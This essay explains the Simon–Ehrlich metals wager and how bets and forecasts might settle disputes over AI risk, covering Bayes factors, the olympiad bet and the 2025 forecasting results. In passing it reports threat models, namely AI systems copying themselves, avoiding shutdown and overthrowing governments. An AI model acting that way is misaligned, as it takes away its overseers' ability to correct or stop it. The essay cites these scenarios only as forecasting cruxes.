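# Bets on AI capability and safety measures, modelled on the Simon–Ehrlich wager

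## What was the Simon–Ehrlich wager?

The Simon–Ehrlich wager was a bet between Julian Simon, an American economist, and Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, on whether five metals would become more expensive or cheaper between 1980 and 1990. Simon bet on cheaper and won. The sum was small, but the bet was part of a much larger disagreement about whether a growing human population would run short of the things it needs, and it is still described in environmental economics textbooks. Although Simon and Ehrlich disagreed about the distant future, they agreed on a number that would count as evidence, set a date to check it, and bet money on the result. People who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) could try something similar, using measures of AI capability and safety instead of metal prices.

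### What the two men believed

Ehrlich became famous with *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that sold over two million copies, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet*, an essay by a friend of his. The book led to some twenty appearances on the *Tonight Show*, an American television programme. SEJ's *A Bet, Five Metals And The Future Of The Planet* quotes one in which he told the host that the world held 3.6 billion people, that it was adding about 70 million a year, and that this was too many for the natural systems that supply food and oxygen. He argued that the Earth holds a fixed stock of resources such as copper and tin, so as more people use more each year, less remains and the price climbs. According to a review of the wager's history from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, Ehrlich assumed that higher prices could not expand supply, that use steadily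 shrank it, and that population growth kept pushing demand up, in which case prices have to rise in the long run.

Simon had once worried about population growth too, but changed his mind around 1969. By 1980 he held that more people bring more minds, and that human ingenuity is the most important resource. *Resources and Population*, a short article he wrote for physicists in 1996, explains how he thought shortages end. More people and higher incomes raise demand, which pushes prices up. High prices make it worthwhile to look for new deposits and substitutes. Most of those who look fail, but a few succeed, and their discoveries leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never happened. On this view, the right measure of copper's economic scarcity is its price, which reflects how much people must give up to get it, rather than the amount left in the ground.

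The two theories differ on what happens after a price rise. Ehrlich expected the rise to continue because nothing could relieve it, while Simon expected it to cause its own reversal. Tin in the 1980s followed Simon's pattern, though politics also played a part. High prices in the late 1970s led packagers to switch to aluminium and plastic, and prospectors found rich new deposits in the Brazilian Amazon. Producing countries tried to hold the price up by keeping tin off the market until their agreement ran out of money, and the price fell by more than half in the six months after October 1985. Simon's theory explains the substitutes and the new mines much better than the timing of the cartel's collapse, but the outcome of a bet on tin depends on both.

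### The challenge, and why Ehrlich took it

Simon issued the challenge in 1980 in *Social Science Quarterly*. Ehrlich had once written that a gambler should take "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000", and Simon complained that people who made such statements faced no penalty for being wrong. Simon thought the England bet too silly to pursue and proposed another. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager 25 years on* (Desrochers, 2015) recounts that he offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials "will not rise in the long run". He excluded materials whose prices governments controlled, presumably because an official price can stay the same while a shortage gets worse. The other side could choose any other raw material, including grain and oil, and any date more than a year away.

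Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, the physicists John Holdren and John Harte. According to a *Wired* profile of Simon, excerpted in the mailing-list post *ECON* (Dunn, 1997), they agreed to "accept Simon's astonishing offer before other greedy people jump in". Later accounts from Ehrlich's side are more grudging. Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote in the 1990s that the scientists had known all along, and had said at the time, that metals were not critical indicators. They considered soils, forests, groundwater and species diversity far better measures of the state of the planet. By this account, they took the bet because Simon would otherwise have kept saying that environmental scientists would not back their words with money, and because they thought they had a good chance of winning. All five of the metals they chose had risen in price between 1950 and 1975.

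These two versions are compatible, because someone can think a measure unimportant and still expect it to move in their favour. The second version does partly reflect hindsight. After losing, Ehrlich still called the metal prices "a minor point" compared with the planet's declining capacity to buffer itself against human impacts, according to Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who wrote about the bet. Legal Planet's essay reports that Ehrlich privately admitted he had not known enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how strongly markets push commodity prices down.

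The complaint has some force, because Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw material, which excluded things without a market price, such as a stable climate, species diversity and topsoil. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a bet on fifteen trends of that kind, and Simon declined. Ehrlich can fairly be criticised for not choosing grain, which the original offer allowed and which was much closer to the famines that *The Population Bomb* had forecast. But whoever sets the options in a bet like this has already settled part of the argument, even if the other side chooses freely among them.

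### The contract

The two sides drew up their contract in October 1980. Ehrlich's group bought, on paper only, $200 worth of each of five metals at their prices on 29 September 1980: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals were worth more than $1,000 in total on 29 September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich's group the difference, and if they were worth less, Ehrlich's group would pay Simon.

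A fixed set of items whose combined change decides a bet is a *basket*, and the single number that sums up the basket is an *index*. Here the index is an average. For each metal, take the final price, divide it by the rise in consumer prices since the base date, and divide again by the starting price. That gives a ratio *r*, which is 1 if the metal has exactly kept pace with inflation. Then:

Index = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + *r*₄ + *r*₅) ÷ 5

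Payment = $1,000 × (Index − 1)

Simon pays Ehrlich if the payment is positive, and Ehrlich pays Simon if it is negative. The ratios are averaged without weights because the stakes were equal. Each $200 holding ends up worth $200 × *r*, so the five together are worth $200 times the sum of the ratios, or $1,000 times their average.

Tin, for example, cost $8.72 a pound on the base date and $3.88 ten years later, according to the *Wired* passage that Dunn copied. Ehrlich's $200 therefore bought about 22.9 pounds, which were worth $89 in 1990. US consumer prices had risen by about 58 per cent, so that $89 had the buying power of $56 in 1980. The ratio *r* for tin is 0.28, and the holding lost $144. Chromium fell from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound, a drop of 5 per cent before adjusting for inflation and 40 per cent after, which left the chromium holding worth $120.

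In October 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07 from Ehrlich, mailed from California. There was no note with it (Kestenbaum, 2014).

### What the cheque measured

Most accounts infer from the $576 cheque that the $1,000 basket lost 57.6 per cent of its real value. The Independent Institute's review gives a joint fall of 57 per cent. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), by the data scientist Hannah Ritchie, also has the basket dropping by $576. But *Luck or insight* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) gives a real fall of only 36 per cent, which would make the payment about $360 if it equalled the basket's real loss in value.

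The two figures most likely differ because they are in different years' dollars. The formula gives the loss in 1980 dollars, but Ehrlich wrote the cheque in 1990, after consumer prices had risen by a factor of 1.58. His $576.07 was therefore worth about $365 in 1980 dollars, or 36.5 per cent of the original $1,000, which matches Pooley and Tupy's figure almost exactly. If this explanation is right, the index stood at about 0.635.

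The prices of the individual metals support this reading. The table takes the tin and chromium prices from the *Wired* passage and the inflation-adjusted figures for the other three metals from Our World in Data. The unadjusted changes for those three were calculated by reversing the adjustment for 58 per cent inflation.

| Metal | Change before inflation adjustment | Change after inflation adjustment |
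|---|---|---|
| Tin | down 56% | down 72% |
| Tungsten | down at least 37% | down more than 60% |
| Chromium | down 5% | down 40% |
| Copper | up 20–26% | down 20–24% |
| Nickel | up by roughly half | down slightly |

The final values of the five holdings add up to about $600 in 1980 dollars, a fall of about 40 per cent. The sources use different price series, so an exact match with 36 per cent would be surprising. But a fall of 57.6 per cent is inconsistent with these values, because it would leave the whole basket worth $424, and four of the metals alone were worth more than that. Tin, chromium and copper were together worth about $330, and nickel, which had barely changed, was worth nearly $200.

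The table also helps correct an error that appears in both popular and scholarly accounts of the bet. *Luck or skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010), the paper that economists usually cite on the bet, reports that the unadjusted prices of all five metals fell, citing a 1990 magazine article. The *Wired* profile likewise says that every price fell "without a single exception", and does not mention inflation at that point. Paul and Anne Ehrlich wrote that only three of the five fell. They had a motive to play down their loss, but the arithmetic supports their account. If copper lost about a quarter of its real value while consumer prices rose by 58 per cent, then a pound of copper cost more dollars in 1990 than in 1980. All five metals became cheaper relative to other goods, but the dollar prices of copper and nickel rose.

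The change in chromium's price is less certain than the rest. Our World in Data, using annual averages from the United States Geological Survey, reports only a slight fall in real terms. That would mean chromium rose in nominal dollars and only two of the five metals fell. The two series may price different chromium products. The discrepancy doesn't change who won, but it shows that careful people can still get different numbers from an index of only five items with public prices and a one-line formula.

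### Who stood to lose what

The contract exposed Simon to larger potential losses than Ehrlich's group. The group could lose at most $1,000 in 1980 dollars, and only if all five metals became free. Simon's potential loss was unlimited because there was no cap on how far prices could rise. He would have owed $2,000 if the basket had tripled in real value, and $9,000 if it had risen tenfold.

Reason's *Betting on Humanity's Future* describes the wager as a futures contract that required Simon to sell Ehrlich the same quantities of metal ten years later at 1980 prices. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats it as a short sale, in which someone sells an asset they don't own and must buy it back later at the market price. A short seller gains at most the original price and can lose many times as much. Simon made a real concession by taking this position on metals that his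 opponents had picked, without asking for payment in return, so the bet is a better test of his confidence than of Ehrlich's.

Because the payment grew with the size of the price change, neither man's acceptance of the bet shows by itself which direction he thought more likely. Suppose someone in 1980 thought the basket had an 80 per cent chance of losing a tenth of its value and a 20 per cent chance of tripling. This person thinks prices will probably fall, but would still do well to take Ehrlich's side, which would lose $100 four times in five and gain $2,000 one time in five, for an average gain of $320. Ehrlich seems to have thought a modest rise was probable, but the contract also rewarded a belief in a small chance of a very large rise. Someone who held only that belief could lose the bet without having been wrong.

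### Odds, implied probability and betting markets

Most bets are simpler than this one, because they depend on whether something happens and the stakes are fixed in advance. The *odds* are the ratio of the two sides' stakes. At even money, both sides stake the same amount, say $100 each. At odds of 4 to 1 against, one person risks $10 to win $40.

Someone who risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b* breaks even on average if the event has a chance of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). This chance is the bet's *implied probability*, at which the bet is fair to both sides. Risking $10 to win $40 gives an implied probability of 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. Anyone should want to bet on the event if they think it more likely than that, and against it if they think it less likely. Even money implies 50 per cent, so if Ehrlich meant his line about England literally, he thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance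 that the country would be gone by 2000.

Simon and Ehrlich could have bet in this way too. They would have needed a *threshold*, a value the index must pass for one side to win, such as 1.0 for any real rise. In a $1,000 bet at even money on that threshold, Ehrlich would have lost $1,000 whether metal prices fell by 1 per cent or by 60, and Simon could have lost no more than $1,000.

A *betting market*, often called a prediction market, lets a crowd set the odds by trading, whereas in a private bet two people agree on them. The usual contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of 30 per cent. A trader who thinks the chance is 50 per cent expects to make 20 cents on each contract, and so buys. This buying raises the price until enough traders who disagree are willing to sell. Anyone can read the price as a rough summary of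 the traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each put in.

### From metals to AI

The dispute about AI is similar. The concerned side thinks it fairly likely that AI systems will exceed human abilities before anyone knows how to control them, and that the result could be a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The sceptical side thinks this very unlikely. Some sceptics expect progress to stall, while others expect developers to fix the dangers as they appear, a view close to Simon's about shortages.

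Copying the wager would mean finding a counterpart for three features of the 1980 contract. The first is the basket of five metals. It measured scarcity more fairly than one metal could, since a new mine or a failed cartel might swing any single price. Both men accepted that higher prices would count for Ehrlich and lower prices for Simon. Some measures of AI do not clearly favour either side, because people disagree about whether a more capable system is a cause for worry.

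The second feature is the inflation adjustment. Prices rose generally in the 1980s, and neither man attributed this to a scarcity of metals. Dividing the metal prices by a consumer price index removed the general rise and left the price changes they disagreed about. Economists call an index used this way a *deflator*, and it has no obvious equivalent for test scores or accident counts.

The third is the fixed ten-year term. It gave new mines time to open and kept either man from ending the bet while he was ahead, but it also made the outcome depend on prices on two particular days. Kiel and colleagues calculated that Ehrlich would have won over most other ten-year periods since 1900. Ten years is also a very long time in AI, and some people who are concerned about AI doubt that anyone would be alive to collect.

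## What would a bet add to the dispute about AI risk?

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI, "anywhere, anytime". Alexander is concerned about AI risk and co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which one ending has a superintelligent AI kill almost everyone in 2030. Pinker has doubted such scenarios in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) recalls that Alexander wanted the debate to have "money on the line".

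In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declines, calling debates with an audience vote a spectator sport that reduces a complex issue to two options and favours whoever has the sharper put-downs. He writes that he shares Alexander's appreciation of bets, but asks whether they shouldn't be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion".

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agrees with Pinker that a public debate is a bad way to find out what AI will do. He had wanted a debate not to find the truth but to make Pinker answer on stage for his public writing on AI, which Alexander thought was dishonourable. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked an audience to vote before and after a debate on whether AI is an existential threat. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67 per cent of the audience said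 in the first vote that it is. The second vote could show how well the speakers had done, but it did not depend on what AI went on to do.

### What betting adds to an argument

In much of his letter, Alexander argues about what Pinker has predicted in the past. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at puzzles such as adding one trophy to two, and in 2023 he said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The first prediction is easy to score because anyone can give the puzzle to a model. GPT-4 could solve it, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The second is much harder to score because Pinker didn't name the quantity he doubted would grow exponentially. A test score capped at 100 per cent can't rise exponentially for long, but the revenue of AI companies can. Alexander answers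 with a chart of progress since 2023, and Pinker could reasonably reply that he had some other measure in mind. If they had bet in 2023, they would have had to choose the measure then.

They would also have had to choose a date. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker complains that he hasn't attached dates to those odds. The complaint is fair, because without a date no one can ever say that the event failed to happen.

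Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for betting on scientific disputes since around 1990. In his view, scientists build careers on publications, citations and grants, which all depend on impressing colleagues, who may prefer fashionable or safe claims. A scientist who is right too early can end up with nothing. A bet pays whoever was right, regardless of what their colleagues thought at the time, and people without credentials can take part on the same terms as professors. Hanson wanted markets in scientific claims, so that the public could read informed opinion from the odds, but his point about incentives applies just as well to a bet between two people.

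Hanson's colleague Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit" in 2012, in defence of the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had offered to bet a television host on the presidential race. Commentators who exaggerate their confidence risk no money on the claim unless they bet on it. Suppose a commentator says an event is 90 per cent likely, and an opponent offers a bet at an implied probability of 80 per cent, so that the commentator risks $80 to win $20. A commentator who believes the 90 per cent figure expects to gain $10 on average (0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $80). One who privately thinks the chance is 50 per cent, and said 90 because it sounds better, expects to lose $30.

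Bets could penalize careless claims on both sides of the AI dispute. Pinker calls most of the catastrophe scenarios preposterous, and *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes him calling odds like Alexander's "moods with decimal points". That phrase is a good description of a probability with no money behind it, but it fits less well when someone has bet on the number, since people who choose their odds carelessly will lose money to people who take more care. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction itself, so the bets have to be on predictions about earlier events.

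A bet also leaves a public record that readers can compare with what the bettor says later. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has long been sceptical of an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months. According to Metacast's description of an earlier podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu thought an intelligence explosion wasn't plausible. In November 2026 Erdil gave one a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. Without a number from the earlier episode, readers can't tell whether he changed his mind a great deal or whether 15 per cent is roughly what he meant by implausible all along.

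### Objections

The size of a bet is a poor guide to how sure someone is, because it also depends on their wealth and their taste for risk. There is a standard rule, the Kelly criterion, for gamblers who want their money to grow as fast as possible in the long run. If *p* is the gambler's own probability and *q* is the implied probability of the bet on offer, then:

Fraction of wealth to stake = (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

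The size of a bet depends on the bettor's wealth and caution as well as their confidence. Someone who thinks an event is 50 per cent likely, and can bet on it at odds that imply 35 per cent, should stake 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or 23 per cent of their wealth. That is $2,300 for a student with $10,000 and $2.3 million for a company founder with $10 million, although both hold the same belief. Most people would find 23 per cent reckless and stake far less. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a public bet on economic growth in which Andrew Ho put up $200,000 and the economist Benjamin Moll put up $40,000 on the same side. The difference in their stakes doesn't show that Ho is five times as confident.

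The reply is to look at the odds and ignore the stakes. Anyone who bets on an event at 35 per cent, with an amount they would mind losing, presumably thinks it more likely than that. The bet gives only a lower limit on their estimate, which could be 40 per cent or 95, but the limit is the same for the student and the founder. The objection still partly applies to the idea of a bet as a tax, because $100 means nothing to a millionaire. For a millionaire, most of the penalty has to come from the embarrassment of losing. Ehrlich lost less than $600, and people were still writing about it more than thirty years later.

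For similar reasons, a refusal to bet is weak evidence about a person's sincerity. People turn down bets because they dislike gambling, because the sum is too small to justify the paperwork, or because the terms are bad. Pinker turned down a contest that an audience would decide, which is different from refusing to bet on a prediction about AI.

A second complaint is that someone can win a bet by drafting or reading the contract more carefully, without knowing more about the world. Alexander (2026), an enthusiast for forecasting, complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that betting markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". The two sides may also be unable to agree on a contract. In 2004 the climate scientist Richard Lindzen reportedly said he would bet that global temperatures would be lower in twenty years. James Annan, who expected warming, contacted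 him, and they exchanged proposals but never agreed on terms.

Two people who try to draft a bet and can't write down what would prove either of them wrong have learned that their disagreement was already vague, even if they never bet. Annan's attempt was worth making for that reason, because readers could compare the bet that Lindzen's remark suggested with the bets he would actually accept. But drafting can't remove the temptation to bet on whatever is easy to measure. Simon and Ehrlich settled on metals because metals have published prices, and people negotiating over AI will be similarly tempted to use test scores.

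The loser may also learn nothing. In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace bet £500 that he could prove to John Hampden, a flat-Earther, that the Earth is round. The referee ruled for Wallace after his demonstration, but Hampden never accepted the result and spent years calling him a cheat. Ehrlich was far more civil about losing, but he too still thought he had been right about what mattered. The people who stand to learn from a bet are mostly the onlookers, who have less pride at stake and can calculate how much they should learn.

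### How much one result can prove

The tool for this is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable an outcome was on one view than on the other. An onlooker starts with some odds between the two views, and after the result comes in:

New odds = old odds × Bayes factor

For example, Erdil disagrees with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the two discussed their disagreement on a podcast in November 2026. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they differ over how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil says about 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo says more than 50.

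This calculation takes Erdil's probability for the explosion as 20 per cent and Kokotajlo's as 50. If the explosion happens, the Bayes factor is 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 in Kokotajlo's favour. If it doesn't, Erdil gave that outcome 80 per cent and Kokotajlo 50, so the factor is 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 in Erdil's favour. Someone who began with no preference between them would then put 71 per cent on Kokotajlo's view in the first case and 62 per cent on Erdil's in the second. These changes are modest for an event that would be among the most dramatic in history, because neither man ruled out either outcome. The explosion wouldn't prove Erdil wrong, since he gave it a substantial chance.

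Kokotajlo and Erdil could still make a bet that both would gladly accept. At an implied probability of 35 per cent, Kokotajlo would risk $35 to win $65. Given his own probability of 50 per cent, he would expect to gain $15 on average (0.5 × $65 − 0.5 × $35). Erdil would expect to gain the same amount given his probability of 20 per cent (0.8 × $35 − 0.2 × $65). A disagreement can therefore be large enough to bet on but too small for the result to settle much.

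The numbers are also less certain than they appear in Patel's summary. In the conversation, Erdil gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a feedback loop driven by better software alone over the next three years. That event is narrower than the one in the summary, and the window, which runs to late 2029, is a year longer. Using 10 rather than 20 per cent for Erdil changes the Bayes factors to 5 and 1.8, which doubles the strength of the evidence if the event happens. Kokotajlo expects humans to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless something substantially slows the AI companies down. If governments did slow them down in 2027, an uneventful 2028 would hardly count against him, so a contract would need a clause that cancels the bet in that case.

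More bets would help, up to a point. Suppose Kokotajlo gave 50 per cent and Erdil 20 per cent on each of a series of questions. If Kokotajlo's figures were right, each answer would on average multiply the odds in his favour by 1.25. If Erdil's were right, each would multiply the odds in Erdil's favour by about 1.21. At that rate, it would take about fifteen independent questions to build up evidence of 20 to 1. But questions about AI are seldom independent. One much better model can raise every score at once, so fifteen results from the same year might provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

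### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

One AI bet has already ended. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the best-known researchers concerned about AI risk, were arguing about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, with plenty of warning in the trends, while Yudkowsky expected jumps. They spent a long time looking for a near-term event on which these views led to different forecasts, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. Their bet consisted of two published probabilities that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest. Christiano gave less than 8 per cent and Yudkowsky gave more than 16.

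In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Yudkowsky won the bet, though he had only been willing to put the chance of gold at 16 per cent or more, against Christiano's 8 per cent. The Bayes factor in Yudkowsky's favour is therefore at least 16 ÷ 8 = 2. A factor of 2 should have moved an onlooker with no preference from 50 to 67 per cent for Yudkowsky's view, to the extent that his forecast followed from that view. If no model had won gold, the factor in Christiano's favour would have been 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

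The bet's wording also mattered. The two had based it partly on the rules of a standing competition for AI systems at the olympiad, which required entrants to publish their code before the contest. Yudkowsky noticed this requirement at the time and dropped it because it could make a correct forecast about ability count as wrong. Neither of the winning models in 2025 was public on the day of the contest, so under the original rule he would have lost the bet despite being right about the models' mathematical ability.

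The result's implications for the danger of AI are less clear. Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought the danger serious before the bet and still do. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance, on the current course, of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The olympiad bet tested two theories about the speed of progress. It would not have tested the view of a sceptic who agreed with Yudkowsky about mathematics but thought that AI would be harmless.

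### Do the two sides expect different things soon?

A bet between the camps needs an event to which they assign different probabilities and that would happen soon enough for the winner to collect. Neither camp is tiny. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the most careful search for events that divide the camps, which took place in April and May 2023. The researchers, who work with the Forecasting Research Institute, called their method an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

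They recruited 22 people, eleven for each side. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, generalists with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and wrote forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

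The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 per cent at the start to 0.12 per cent at the end, and the concerned participants' median went from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said that any changes they made weren't due to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's case well.

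The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The concerned group said they would worry less if several more years of progress passed without one. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

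There is a reason to expect small numbers like this. Suppose some question would settle the whole dispute, in the sense that both sides would put the chance of catastrophe at *a* if the answer were yes and at *b* if it were no. Until the answer arrives, each side's estimate is an average of *a* and *b*, weighted by how probable that side thinks a yes. Write *p*₁ for the concerned side's probability of a yes and *p*₂ for the sceptics'. Then:

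Gap = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × (*a* − *b*)

If a yes would bring everyone to 30 per cent and a no would bring everyone to 5, then *a* − *b* is 25 points, and the two sides can be 20 points apart only if they differ by 80 points on the near-term question, for example at 90 and 10 per cent. A disagreement that wide about the next few years would be hard to miss. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly argue, though informally, that if a single question could remove most of a large disagreement, the people involved would probably disagree less already.

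The groups differed more about the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups were closer on the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, a broad category that included extinction, a collapse in population and widespread misery. The median was 40 per cent for the concerned and 30 for the sceptics. On these figures, much of the dispute is about timing, which bets can settle in principle, but most of the dates are too far off for a bet to be useful.

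The near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many AI abilities did not make strong cruxes, although they are the things people most often bet on and the easiest to measure. The groups' best questions also differed. The concerned group's tended to be about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and research on it, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. A bet could therefore be informative to one side and nearly irrelevant to the other, much as metal prices were informative to Simon but, in the end, a minor point to Ehrlich.

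The study was small, and the way the organisers found their concerned participants makes it risky to generalise about how common each view is. It also dates from 2023, so some of its questions may be much better or worse cruxes now, and the participants' views may have changed over three eventful years. Looking for better questions has become far cheaper because AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, as Alexander reports. However, a crux depends on a conditional forecast, such as how likely a catastrophe would be *if* METR found those abilities, and he lists conditional forecasts first among the things that AI forecasters have yet to show they can do.

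The collaboration's final figures also give the Bayes factor for catastrophe, the event in dispute. The concerned group put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, so a catastrophe would favour the concerned group by a factor of about 167. No catastrophe would favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25 (99.88 ÷ 80), because the concerned group also considers that the more likely outcome. Reaching 2100 safely would therefore be weaker evidence between these two forecasts than the absence of an intelligence explosion in 2028 would be between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's, and sceptics can't count on time alone to prove them right.

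### How well did forecasters see 2025 coming?

A larger group has already had its forecasts scored. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict how AI would change during 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the 421 responses. The respondents leaned towards concern about AI. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. The survey therefore allows a comparison between people who expect powerful AI very soon and people who expect it somewhat later, but not between believers and outright sceptics.

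Five of the questions concerned *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test tasks on which researchers score AI models. The median forecasts were mostly close:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
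| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of the starting scores were out of date almost at once. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent and the best SWE-Bench Verified score from 55 to 71.7 per cent. The organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened, so some people made their forecasts from old figures. The forecasts were far off on only one benchmark, Cybench, which tests hacking ability. Among the few dozen people who explained their answers, many had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on such a test because doing so would attract scrutiny.

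The forecasters did less well on danger. The survey asked whether each of the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models would go up a step during the year. The median forecaster gave 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously, and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three went up. One way to score a set of forecasts is to multiply the probabilities given to what happened, which here comes to 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.3, or 0.117. Someone who had said 50 per cent to everything would have scored 0.125. The median forecasts of risk were therefore about as good as tossing a coin, though three questions are very few to judge by. A fourth question, on the power to persuade people, could not be settled because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025, and a bet on it would have needed a rule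 for that case.

The biggest surprise was revenue. The forecasters, who pay close attention to AI, apparently underestimated how much businesses would pay for it. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an old number for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the real starting point at about $6.4 billion, but even someone who began there and tripled it, as the bolder forecasters were doing, would have reached only $19.2 billion. Forecasters also overestimated public concern. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did.

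Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, who did better by a small margin that could easily be chance. The early group had made bolder benchmark forecasts, so the two groups had something to bet on, but a year of results did not clearly favour either. Some people with very different timelines differ even less in their benchmark forecasts. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has expected human-level AI around 2031, while Erdil has publicly argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial part of that disagreement is over what benchmark scores mean, since a person can expect scores to climb quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when machines will be able to do everyone's job. Two people who disagree in this way could bet on FrontierMath every year without either having a reason to change his mind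 about when human-level AI will arrive.

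## How could AI capability measures be combined into a basket?

At least two bets about AI have used a basket. In both, the bettors agreed to count how many items on a list had happened by a set date, whereas Simon and Ehrlich averaged price changes. In each bet, the side that expected slower progress wrote the list.

### Seven milestones, two needed

In April 2022 a post on the web forum LessWrong gave a more than 30 per cent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach at most one of seven milestones by a set date. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do about as wide a range of things as people can.) Barnett later reviewed the list and found fault with nearly every item.

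| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed past 90% within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ operations, or one using $1 billion of computing at rental prices | The existing trend would pass this in 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed no real insight |
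| Over 80% on the hardest part of APPS, a programming test | Wrong programs could pass its checks |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had been led to believe |
| A robot that washes and stacks dishes at nearly human speed | Still thought this one was hard |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

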